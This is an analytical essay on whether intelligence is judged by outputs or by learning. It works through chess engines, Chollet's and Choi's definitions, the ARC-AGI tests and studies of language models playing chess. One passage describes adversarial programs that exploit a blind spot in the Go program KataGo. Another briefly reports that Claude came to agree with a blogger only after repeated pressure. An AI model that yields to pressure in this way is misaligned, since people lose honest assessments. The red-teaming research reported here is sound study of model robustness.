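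The table's outputs could be worse than an engine's in one respect. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. In a drawn position, a table that records only results does not distinguish between a move that sets the opponent difficult problems and one that leads to a dead position, as long as both keep the draw. It would never lose, and it would punish any mistake that turned a draw into a loss, but it might give a fallible opponent fewer chances to make one. Stockfish chooses moves that keep up the pressure, and it wins games even against very strong rivals. In a tournament against a mixed field, it could finish ahead of a player that never makes a mistake. By the output view's standard, Stockfish would then be more intelligent than the perfect table, and the reader's puzzling intuition that imperfect play can show more intelligence than perfect play would be correct.

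## The case that intelligence is learning, not skill

Stockfish and a tablebase choose their moves differently, but neither improves by playing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) denies that programs like these are intelligent. He argues that intelligence is the process of acquiring skills, and that a skill such as playing chess well is only a product of that process.

### Two ways to buy a skill

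Chollet thinks people are right to infer intelligence from skill when they judge each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and whatever let them learn chess would have let them learn many other things. The inference fails for a machine that became good at chess some other way. Chollet therefore rejects the complaint that Deep Blue's critics moved the goalposts. He says that building a champion chess program took intelligence on the researchers' part, and that people confused the product with the process that made it.

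Developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge. Chollet's example is an engineer who works out the solution to an IQ test puzzle and writes it as a program. The program will solve the puzzle, but it is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He puts Deep Blue in the same category.

Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. A program could store every situation it has met along with a good response, and handle a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. It would have very little power to generalise, but with unlimited practice it could still master any video game, because every new situation would be close to one it had stored. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked roughly like this. One of them, OpenAI Five, practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat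 top human players. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found strategies that beat it reliably.

The argument from built-in knowledge is less convincing for chess than for the IQ puzzle. An engineer who programs the solution to a puzzle already knows it, but Deep Blue's engineers did not know which moves would beat Kasparov and could probably not have beaten him themselves. The program's victory is good evidence of their brilliance as engineers, but not of their skill at chess, which was much worse than the program's. A defender of the output view can therefore say that the engineers were intelligent at designing programs and Deep Blue was intelligent at chess. To reject the claim about Deep Blue, Chollet needs a definition on which skill alone does not count as intelligence.

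### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Value is how much the person measuring cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. The full version also averages over the courses of training a system might go through, and gives no credit for those that fall short of that level.

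Chollet measures the remaining terms by the lengths of computer programs. For chess, the reference is the shortest program that plays at the required rating. Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies, so a system that starts with nine-tenths of it has priors of 0.9. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. A repeated lesson adds nothing if the system has already absorbed it, but for a slow learner, every repetition counts until the system has learned the lesson.

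Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a successful program has to differ from one that only fits the training examples. Chollet's example uses points on a line. In training, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest program that fits is "true if above zero". The test point is −0.1, which is "true", so the short program fails. A longer program that remembers both training points and copies the answer of the nearer one succeeds. If the shortest program that fit the training examples also passed the test, the difficulty would be zero and the task would add nothing to the system's score.

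Chollet's measure of difficulty takes account of whatever the developers built in. A hand-written chess program that plays like a grandmaster as soon as it is switched on has nothing left to learn, so the measured difficulty is close to zero, and so is the program's intelligence. The formula also assigns intelligence only to the part of a system that does the learning. In Chollet's terms, the procedure that trains a neural network is an "intelligent system", while the finished network, like the copy of Stockfish on someone's phone, is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence.

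Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and accepts that other definitions may be valid in other contexts. The formula is mainly useful for showing whether a score should rise or fall. Adding knowledge or training data about the task should lower the score, and a test that departs further from the training should raise it.

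### A thousand games or forty million

Suppose two programs, Quick and Slow, start with only the rules of chess and both reach a rating of 2500. Quick needs a thousand games and Slow needs forty million. On the output view, they are equally intelligent at chess because their expected score against each other is 50%.

To apply Chollet's formula, suppose that the rules supply a tenth of the shortest program that plays at 2500. Quick learns every relevant lesson the first time, so its experience is 0.9, and its priors and experience add up to 1. Slow has to meet each lesson twenty times on average, so its experience is 18 and its total is 18.1. If everything else is equal, Quick is about eighteen times as intelligent as Slow. This gap is much smaller than the gap in games played, because many of Slow's games may have contained nothing relevant and so would not count. But forty million games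 also cover far more of chess than a thousand do and leave less to generalise to, so Slow's generalisation difficulty would probably be lower and the true ratio higher.

On the process view, the ranking depends on how the finished programs choose their moves. If training had left them with identical code, Block would have no reason to rank one above the other, but Chollet would still rank Quick's training procedure far above Slow's. That difference doesn't matter to someone who needs a strong player for a match tomorrow, but anyone who needs a program to learn an unfamiliar game by next week should probably choose Quick.

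### A program that taught itself

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published training figures for AlphaZero, a real program that resembles Slow. It began with the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings, and it learned only by playing against itself. It played 44 million games in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips, and overtook the Stockfish of the time after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

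AlphaZero learned from 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It was a very inefficient learner in its use of games, though it learned in less time than any person ever has. It also used a lot of computation, since 5,000 chips running for nine hours do as much work as one chip running for five years. Chollet accepts that efficiency could reasonably be measured in time, computation, energy or risk, and says he chose information because it seemed the most useful for research at the time. Anyone who claims that a system learns efficiently therefore has to specify the resource, just as anyone quoting a chess rating has to specify the time limit.

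The objection about engineers mostly does not apply to AlphaZero. Its engineers gave it no human games, opening theory or piece values. They did supply the rules, search method, network design and learning procedure, but AlphaZero had to learn that a rook is usually worth more than a bishop. The same method also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, after training from scratch on each.

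Chollet's objection about data applies to AlphaZero, because the rules of chess let a computer generate as many practice games as its owners can pay for. He also objected that AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted it into AlphaTensor, a 2022 system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, but people first had to restate the problem as a game.

Comparing AlphaZero's 44 million games with a grandmaster's thousands is unfair by Chollet's own standard, because he holds that fair comparisons need similar priors. According to a theory he adopts from developmental psychology, people are born expecting the world to contain lasting objects and agents with goals, and they have some innate sense of number and space. AlphaZero had none of this, so some of its practice made up for what evolution gives people.

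Chollet admits that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He also distinguishes innate knowledge, which a test should control for, from innate ways of learning, which he equates with intelligence. He concedes that the boundary between them is partly subjective. How badly AlphaZero compares with a child depends on where someone draws that boundary.

### Measuring a program by its length

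Kang-Sin Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* is about a different kind of economy. Choi ignores training and measures how much a system can do for its size:

intelligence density = log<sub>2</sub>(number of independent outputs) / description length in bits

Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. The description length includes the program and all its stored data.

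Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of every product from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99 has 9,801 entries of about 14 bits each, or roughly 137,000 bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 9,801, which is 13.3, by the table's length in bits gives a density of about 0.0001. The method children learn at school needs only the products up to 9 × 9 and some rules for carrying, which Choi puts at about 667 bits. It gives the same 9,801 answers, so its density is 0.02, about two hundred times higher. It also works for larger numbers without getting any longer. With hundred-digit numbers, it can answer about 10<sup>200</sup> questions, more than a table filling the observable universe could hold, and its density rises to about 1.

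According to Choi, a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit, and only memorises if it needs more storage for every new answer.

Ordinary chess fits this test badly, because it has a fixed board and a finite number of positions. Choi lists a chess engine among the systems that know their domain, but he means an engine that can play on boards of any size. Stockfish plays only on 64 squares, so it is more like another of his examples, a circuit that adds numbers of one fixed width, which he says computes without knowing.

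A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure how good the outputs are. Choi leaves correctness to a separate, outside judge. Suppose a programmer changes Stockfish so that it always plays its lowest-rated move. The change adds almost nothing to the program's length, and the new version responds to just as many positions, so its density hardly changes, but it would lose to beginners. Choi would call it a powerful but badly calibrated system, whereas on the output view it is one of the least intelligent chess players possible.

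Choi believes his ratio already deals with Chollet's worry about bought skill, because a lookup table scores badly however much data went into it. That is only partly right, since a short program can also take forty million games to train. Choi acknowledges that learning efficiency is something Chollet's definition captures and his own does not. The definitions give these verdicts on four programs that all have a rating of 2500:

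| Program | Output view | Chollet's definition | Choi's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in 1,000 games | Equal | High, for the training procedure | Depends on its length |
| Learned in 40 million games | Equal | Low, for the training procedure | Depends on its length |
| Written by hand | Equal | Close to zero | Depends on its length |
| Ready-made lookup table | Equal | Close to zero | Very low |

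### Whether learning is one more kind of output

The main reply to the learning view is that learning is also something a system does, and testers score it by its outputs. Chollet wrote that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is "a meta-task" that involves acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. A defender of the output view can treat that exception as one more domain, in which success means doing well at unfamiliar tasks after little practice.

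Chollet's proposal for improving contests between game-playing programs fits this description. A judge would take a program trained on one game, invent several variants that its developers had never seen, and measure how much practice the program needed to reach a set standard at each. The judge would not have to look at the code. Chollet and a defender of the output view could agree on every score and still disagree about which domain the word "intelligence" should apply to.

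The reply works less well against the formula, which accounts for prior knowledge that the scores leave out. Suppose two students learn a new chess variant equally quickly, but one of them had spent years playing a very similar variant. Their test outputs are the same, so they tie on the output view. Chollet would rank the student without that experience higher, and to do so he has to know what each of them knew beforehand.

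Testers can try to make that history irrelevant by keeping the tasks secret and unlike anything available for practice. This is the same kind of rule as denying Jones a second chessboard, and it works only as long as the tasks really are unfamiliar.

### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, Chollet built a test on these principles called ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), a set of a thousand puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and its correct output, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. One rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to find the shape that appears most often. Every puzzle is different, and none requires knowledge beyond the basic notions of objects, goals, number and space. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private.

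The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. A year later it replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how players have to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning.

The score for each level depends on efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation takes the second-best of ten first-time human players as its standard:

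level score = (human's actions / system's actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1

If the human took 10 actions, a system that takes 12 scores 69% and a system that takes 100 scores 1%.

AI systems now score close to full marks on all three tests. The latest scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and come from ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

| Test | Released | Early score | Latest score |
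|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (winner of the 2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (best models at launch) | 100%, or 70.3% in the standard test setup |

Costs fell as well. In December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at $0.50 a puzzle. High scores also no longer require a leading company's model. In December 2026 a small team won the competition's first grand prize by scoring 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source AI and no internet access, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

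These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what it has practised. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. It learned these games more efficiently than most people do, by the measure ARC Prize chose.

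That measure counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The score therefore does not show that the model learns with little computation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score as a separate measure of efficiency. Using fewer actions sometimes also lowers the cost. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra cost about $48,000 to run at medium reasoning effort but about $26,000 at maximum effort, because it reasoned more about each move and needed fewer moves.

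GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 100% and 70.3% differ because of the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, which Chollet considers fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use and rules out tools that contain knowledge of the test.

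He has good reason to exclude such tools. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a hand-built tool, scored 97.1% on a game the tool's designers knew and 0% on one they did not. The designers had used their own knowledge to give the system skill at one game, as Chollet says chess programmers do.

Training data can undermine the tests too. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this happened to the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would leave few puzzles that were truly new to the model. The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave it grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta,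 the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

The foundation tried to make the private games in the third version unlike the public ones. But it does not treat a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are closed, limited environments, according to the Japanese site ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

If the foundation is right about the first two versions, the models became skilled at learning new puzzles through practice, just as AlphaZero became skilled at chess by playing 44 million games. That practice would lower the models' intelligence under Chollet's formula, but not under the output view, since they still solved the puzzles.

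## Does the mechanism predict performance outside the test?

Suppose two players get the same score on a chess test. On the output view they are equally intelligent at whatever the test covered, but anyone choosing between them will also want to know how they would do in positions it left out. Defenders of the process view expect that knowing how each player chooses its moves will help predict this. A defender of the output view can answer that the best guide to future results is more test results. This part of the dispute is empirical, and several recent studies bear on it.

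### Positions that nobody has played

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to distinguish generalisation from memorisation (recalling answers from training) by giving language models 1,500 positions in three sets of 500. The first set contained openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, the researchers played ten random moves for each side and kept only positions missing from the database. For the third, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The models' training data is secret, but it very probably includes the common openings and almost certainly doesn't include the random placements.

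Each model had to name the best move. Stockfish measured how many centipawns the move lost, and an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The average losses for three of the models were:

| Model | Well-known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

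GPT-5 and Gemini did about equally well on the openings, where the difference of two centipawns between them is well within chance. That result didn't predict how they would compare with randomly placed pieces. There, Gemini lost more than twice as much per move and made illegal moves in 52% of the positions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.

Someone who knew how the two models produced their answers could have predicted a gap. GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, writing about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each random placement, while Gemini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The models differ in other ways too, but reasoning also made a large difference to GPT-5's own results. With minimal reasoning, its average loss on the random placements was about 850.

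The two models don't quite tie in the way the process view requires, because they work under different resource limits. One may write the equivalent of fifty pages, while the other has to answer almost at once. A defender of the results-based definition can therefore say that they were never equal.

Pleiss and colleagues go further and conclude that reasoning in these models mainly amplifies what they have memorised. Every 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by about 23% in the well-known openings but by only 4% in the random placements. Their results may also show that reasoning helps in unfamiliar positions. In the positions reached by random moves, GPT-5 made illegal moves more than a fifth of the time with minimal reasoning and never with moderate reasoning. None of those positions was in the database, so the model is unlikely to have been recalling them.

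They also measure generalisation by dividing a model's loss in unfamiliar positions by its loss in familiar ones. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses in all three sets of positions but raised this ratio from about 16 to 25, so by this measure it made GPT-5 worse. Leela, the specialist chess engine, never made an illegal move, but its average loss was 14 times as high in its worst set as in its best (54 centipawns against 4). A player can therefore have a high ratio simply because it is extremely good in familiar positions.

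The random placements differ from the openings in more than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. Depending on the model, positions with check produced between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the set. Checks do not explain all the illegal moves, since GPT-4o's rate in positions without check still rose from 33% after random moves to 52% with random placement. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the same positions, so nobody knows how much worse a human player's moves would have become. They reasonably put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position, and a person who knows them should play more slowly in a strange position but not start breaking them.

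Other tests use unfamiliar positions for the same reason. Kolasani and colleagues argue that games against a random mover are hard to memorise because they quickly become unlike normal chess. Epoch AI generates new positions with a single best move, and in December 2025 every leading model found that move less than 40% of the time. AI companies have released much stronger models since these studies, so the exact scores are out of date, but the method still works for any new model.

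### Two models with the same rating

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison and also tested models under changed conditions. In the study, 13 language models played over 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on Lichess. Several finished below a player that chose legal moves at random, mostly because they forfeited games by giving illegal or unreadable moves.

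Most of the models received a list of the legal moves at every turn. Under that condition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1819. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a far smaller model that Liu and colleagues had trained for chess, had 1776, and their margins of error overlapped widely. (These ratings are on the arena's own scale, where Maia-1100 has 2220 and the random player 1524.) The two models also did about equally well on 1,000 separate positions, until the testers took away the list:

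| Share of moves among Stockfish's top three | With legal moves listed | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 40.2% | 20.2% |

The small model's history probably explains this. Liu and colleagues trained it on discussions of chess and on games from the arena, where most players had the list, and then rewarded it for moves that Stockfish rated highly. They suspect it still relied on memorisation. Anyone who knew how it was trained would have had good reason to test it without the list. On chess puzzles, Gemini solved 14.0% and the small model 10.5%, a smaller gap than the same person might have expected.

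Knowing how the model was trained helped here, but that is different from knowing how it works now. This evidence therefore fits Chollet's view that a system should be judged by how it acquired its skill at least as well as it fits Block's view that it should be judged by its present processing.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) came closer to testing the process itself. It has 3,500 questions in five categories, which run from the rules to written commentary. The best model, GPT-5 with reasoning on, answered 79% correctly overall. It scored 97% on rules and reading the board, but only 40% when it had to pick which of five numbers was nearest to Stockfish's evaluation of a position, where guessing would score 20%. The overall score doesn't show this difference, and two models with the same total could have quite different strengths.

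Wen and colleagues then read the reasoning behind GPT-5's wrong answers and found that the model sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented pieces, and sometimes analysed a position correctly but still chose the wrong move. If misreading the board was a major cause of errors, listing the pieces in the question should help. When the researchers added such a list, scores rose substantially. A model's written reasoning is not always an accurate record of how it reached its answer, but in this case the prediction based on it was correct.

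### Novice or master

ChessBench, a different site from chessbenchllm, reports much weaker play than most recent tests. A July blog post, jonathan's *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), presents a summary of the site's results written by Anthropic's Claude. The summary, *ChessBench* (2026), gives the strongest language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rating of 1149, which it calls novice play. It attributes the weak play entirely to the models losing track of where the pieces are. According to the blog post, Claude at first resisted the blogger's view of language models and agreed after repeated pressure, so its agreement adds little support for that view, and the site's numbers deserve more attention.

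Their main evidence about the board is a "coherence" score, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 0.915. Since neither share can be above 1, at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.810, the limit is 19%.

These scores don't fit the claim that weak play follows from losing track of the board. GPT-5.4 is the most coherent model, but its rating of 1029 is 120 points below that of the less coherent Gemini. Something other than legality must affect the results, and the quality of the legal moves is the obvious candidate.

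The summary's other main evidence is that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of them and 73% with one. But a model can copy a move from a list without knowing where any piece stands. The summary acknowledges that this result doesn't show whether the model failed to remember the board or failed to work out the legal moves from it. Since 27% of the moves were still illegal when the model only had to choose from a list, part of the problem may have been following instructions. The 8% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the positions and the version of the model. In the study by Pleiss and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made legal moves without a list in 98% of the well-known openings and 28% of the random placements.

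Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, which is 1,052 points higher than ChessBench's rating of the same model. Unless the model changed between versions, a difference in models can explain little of the gap. Three other explanations remain.

Reasoning effort could account for a lot of it. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Gemini at high effort and told it to give a detailed analysis before its move. They also supplied the current and earlier positions as text, so the model did not have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The summary of ChessBench doesn't describe its instructions or reasoning settings.

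Forfeits could also have a large effect if the opponents were weak. If Gemini lost 19% of its games through illegal moves and won all the others, it would score 81%, and the Elo formula would put it 252 points above its opponents, however good its legal moves were. A grandmaster who forfeited as often against opponents rated about 900 would be rated close to 1149. But forfeits cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 forfeited at most 8.5% of its games and still finished lower.

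The last possible explanation for the gap is a difference in scale. Bhaskar and colleagues tied their scale to Lichess ratings by using engines of known strength. The summary compares ChessBench's numbers with grandmasters' ratings, although it acknowledges that they may not be interchangeable with human ratings. Only Gemini has a rating from both tests, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the scale and how much from the test. The chessbenchllm list, also tied to Lichess, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro almost the same rating as Bhaskar and colleagues do. The higher rating is therefore better supported, and calling the model a novice depends on treating ChessBench's number as a human rating when it isn't tied to human ratings.

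ChessBench is still right that illegal moves are a real weakness and that a person who has learned the rules rarely makes them. A rating reflects both how often a player makes illegal moves and how good the legal moves are. A coach would expect a list of legal moves to help a great deal if a player lost mainly by breaking the rules, but a player who lost through poor judgement would need different help.

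### Inside a chess network

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess program that plays well without search, which had seemed essential to strong play. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion evaluations, and trained a network to predict them. During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move once, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. Against people, it reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, higher than a typical grandmaster's.

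Knowing how this player works makes some of its failures easy to predict. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The network's input is the current position, with no record of earlier ones, so it cannot detect repetition and will sometimes let a won game end in a draw. A test that presents positions one at a time would never reveal this, however many positions it used.

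A second weakness comes from training the network to predict the chance of winning. In an overwhelming position, almost every move has a chance close to 100%, so the predictions barely favor moves that make progress, and the network can keep moving without giving checkmate. Human opponents usually resign in such positions, but other programs play on, which may partly explain why the network's rating against programs was only about 2300. Ruoss and colleagues added special rules to deal with both weaknesses.

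A network without a search program may still do something like look-ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied this in 2024 using Leela's network with its usual search turned off. They took puzzles with one clearly best line of play and made a small change to each board that spoiled the line. Then they ran the network on the original board while replacing some of its internal numbers with those from the altered board. Most replacements had little effect, but replacing the numbers stored for the square where the player's second move in the line would land often changed the network's choice of first move.

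If the network only recognised good-looking moves, information about a later move should not matter so much to its choice of the present one. Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that carry information between the squares of earlier and later moves, and a simple program that read the network's internal numbers could identify the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. This is good evidence that Leela's network can look ahead, but they had chosen puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

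The two studies are a problem for anyone who judges intelligence by a rough description of the process. The description "a neural network that doesn't search" fits both players, but one of them computes something about future moves, and nobody has shown whether the other does. To rank them, a critic would need to know much more than whether a programmer wrote a search routine.

Later work suggests that these details affect play in unfamiliar positions. Anna Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of the same size as Ruoss's largest on chess alone. It kept choosing legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, which the general language models in Pleiss and colleagues' study often failed to do. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, it adapted somewhat but was weaker than programs that search. Someone who knew the mechanisms would expect this, because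 search works from the rules and needs no experience of the starting position.

### Good moves without good foresight

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, argue that researchers too often treat strong moves as proof of strategic reasoning. They classified 84 chess studies published since 2023, covering people, engines and language models. Choosing a move is a topic in 63 of the studies, and planning over a longer period in only 17. Among the 28 studies of language models, 19 deal with choosing a move and 8 with planning. A player can find a good move by planning, searching or recognising a pattern, and we cannot tell from the move alone which method the player used.

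The counts depend on the two researchers' judgement, since nobody else independently classified the whole set. They also cover only what people have studied, so a lack of tests for planning is no evidence that the systems can't plan. But the point about inference doesn't depend on the counts, and results from QUEEN, the chess model that can explain its moves, illustrate it.

Bhaskar and colleagues asked QUEEN and several language models for the best move in 1,000 tactical puzzles, along with the line of play that should follow. They counted a line as correct if it contained no mistake by either side:

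| Model | First move correct | Whole line correct | Whole line correct when the first move was |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. QUEEN finds the right move much more often than the other two, but when it does, it is slightly less likely than they are to give a sound continuation. Each model sets the length of its own lines, and longer lines offer more chances for mistakes, so the small differences in the last column may mean nothing. Even so, QUEEN's large lead in choosing moves almost disappears when the test also requires a sound continuation.

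QUEEN's explanations are weaker still. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, scored them 2.8 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly and scored its own 3.6. Sol may have favoured its own explanations, but Bhaskar and colleagues also list false descriptions of chess ideas as a limitation of their method. QUEEN may therefore be a worse teacher than Sol, even though it is the stronger player.

A defender of the output view can accept all of this by treating playing and explaining as separate domains. Ciancarini and Pareschi's warning applies to people who see a strong move and assume that the system that made it must also have a human player's other abilities.

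### Go programs with a blind spot

A striking failure outside ordinary tests happened in Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since 2017. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In the final version of the study, their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

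Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It won against KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until the ring could no longer be saved. People could learn the method too. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

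A single rating cannot represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's record against strong players did not reveal the problem because they rarely build such rings of stones against each other, since a human opponent would see the danger and capture the ring or escape.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add examples of the trap to its training. A newly trained attacker won 91% of its games against that version. The second defence alternated for several rounds between training a new attacker and training the defender against it. Another newly trained attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games.

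The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from the design of KataGo's network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it across the board step by step. This might make it hard to recognise a large ring as one connected group. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a different kind of network, which can compare distant points directly. If the explanation were right, this program should have resisted the attack, but a new attacker won 78% of its games against it.

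Some of the defences stopped the earlier attacks, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. So the weakness was more general than any one example of it, and the step-by-step design was not its only cause. A plausible account of how the network worked had led to a wrong prediction, and it took more games to find that out.

### Whether a wider test would be enough

Defenders of the output view have a strong reply to all these examples. An illegal move, a missed draw and a lost game of Go are all outputs. If a test misses them, the test is at fault and should include strange positions, longer games and hostile opponents. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by pitting a hostile opponent against it. Their attacking program could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but the attack didn't require a theory of why KataGo misjudged the ring.

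The reply successfully defends the definition, which always ranks players relative to a chosen range of opponents. But someone has to decide how much the new cases should count, and match results cannot determine that. If KataGo beats every professional and scores 3% against the attacker, its average is 99% when one opponent in a hundred is an attacker and about 52% when half are.

The reply is less satisfactory as practical advice, because testers have to choose the wider test before they know what they will find. Suppose the ring appears by chance in one ordinary game in a million. A test of 10,000 ordinary games would then miss it 99% of the time, yet an opponent who knew about it could create it in nearly every game. An attacker trained to look for such a weakness finds it much faster than testing more ordinary games would, and knowing something about the mechanism can make the search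 faster still. Anyone who learned that Ruoss's network receives no record of earlier positions could design a test for repetition in a few minutes.

Someone who defines intelligence by results still has good reason to study mechanisms. Facts about training, search or the inside of a network can be evidence of how well a system will play in new positions. Similarly, a doctor can use an X-ray to predict how well someone will walk, even though walking well isn't defined by what the X-ray shows.

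Experiments can settle whether knowing how a system works helps predict its performance outside the test. Researchers could select systems with equal scores on one test and ask two groups of forecasters to predict their scores on another. One group would see only the earlier results, and the other would also learn how the systems work. If the second group made better predictions, knowledge of the mechanism would have been useful for those systems and tests. The comparison of Gemini and the small chess model suggests that the second group would sometimes do better. The failed defence in Go is a reason to expect that group to make some confident mistakes too.

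Neither result would decide what "intelligent" means. If the informed forecasters did better, a defender of the output view could say they had become better at predicting outputs, which are what matter. If they did no better, Block could still point to his lookup machine, because if two systems respond alike to every possible input, there is no further performance to predict.

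## From one domain to many

Stockfish can beat every human at chess, but it can't play draughts, add up a bill or learn a card game. Many people think this alone means it isn't intelligent. Their objection differs from Block's objection about mechanism because it would apply even if Stockfish chose its moves exactly as a grandmaster does. A defender of the output view can answer it by still judging results, but on a wider range of tasks.

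In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the problem with testing intelligence in one domain by imagining a change in the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter therefore widen the domain to all computable environments.

### Every environment at once

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Chess fits this pattern, with positions as observations, moves as actions and a reward for winning. So does almost any other game or task. An agent's universal intelligence is:

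Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

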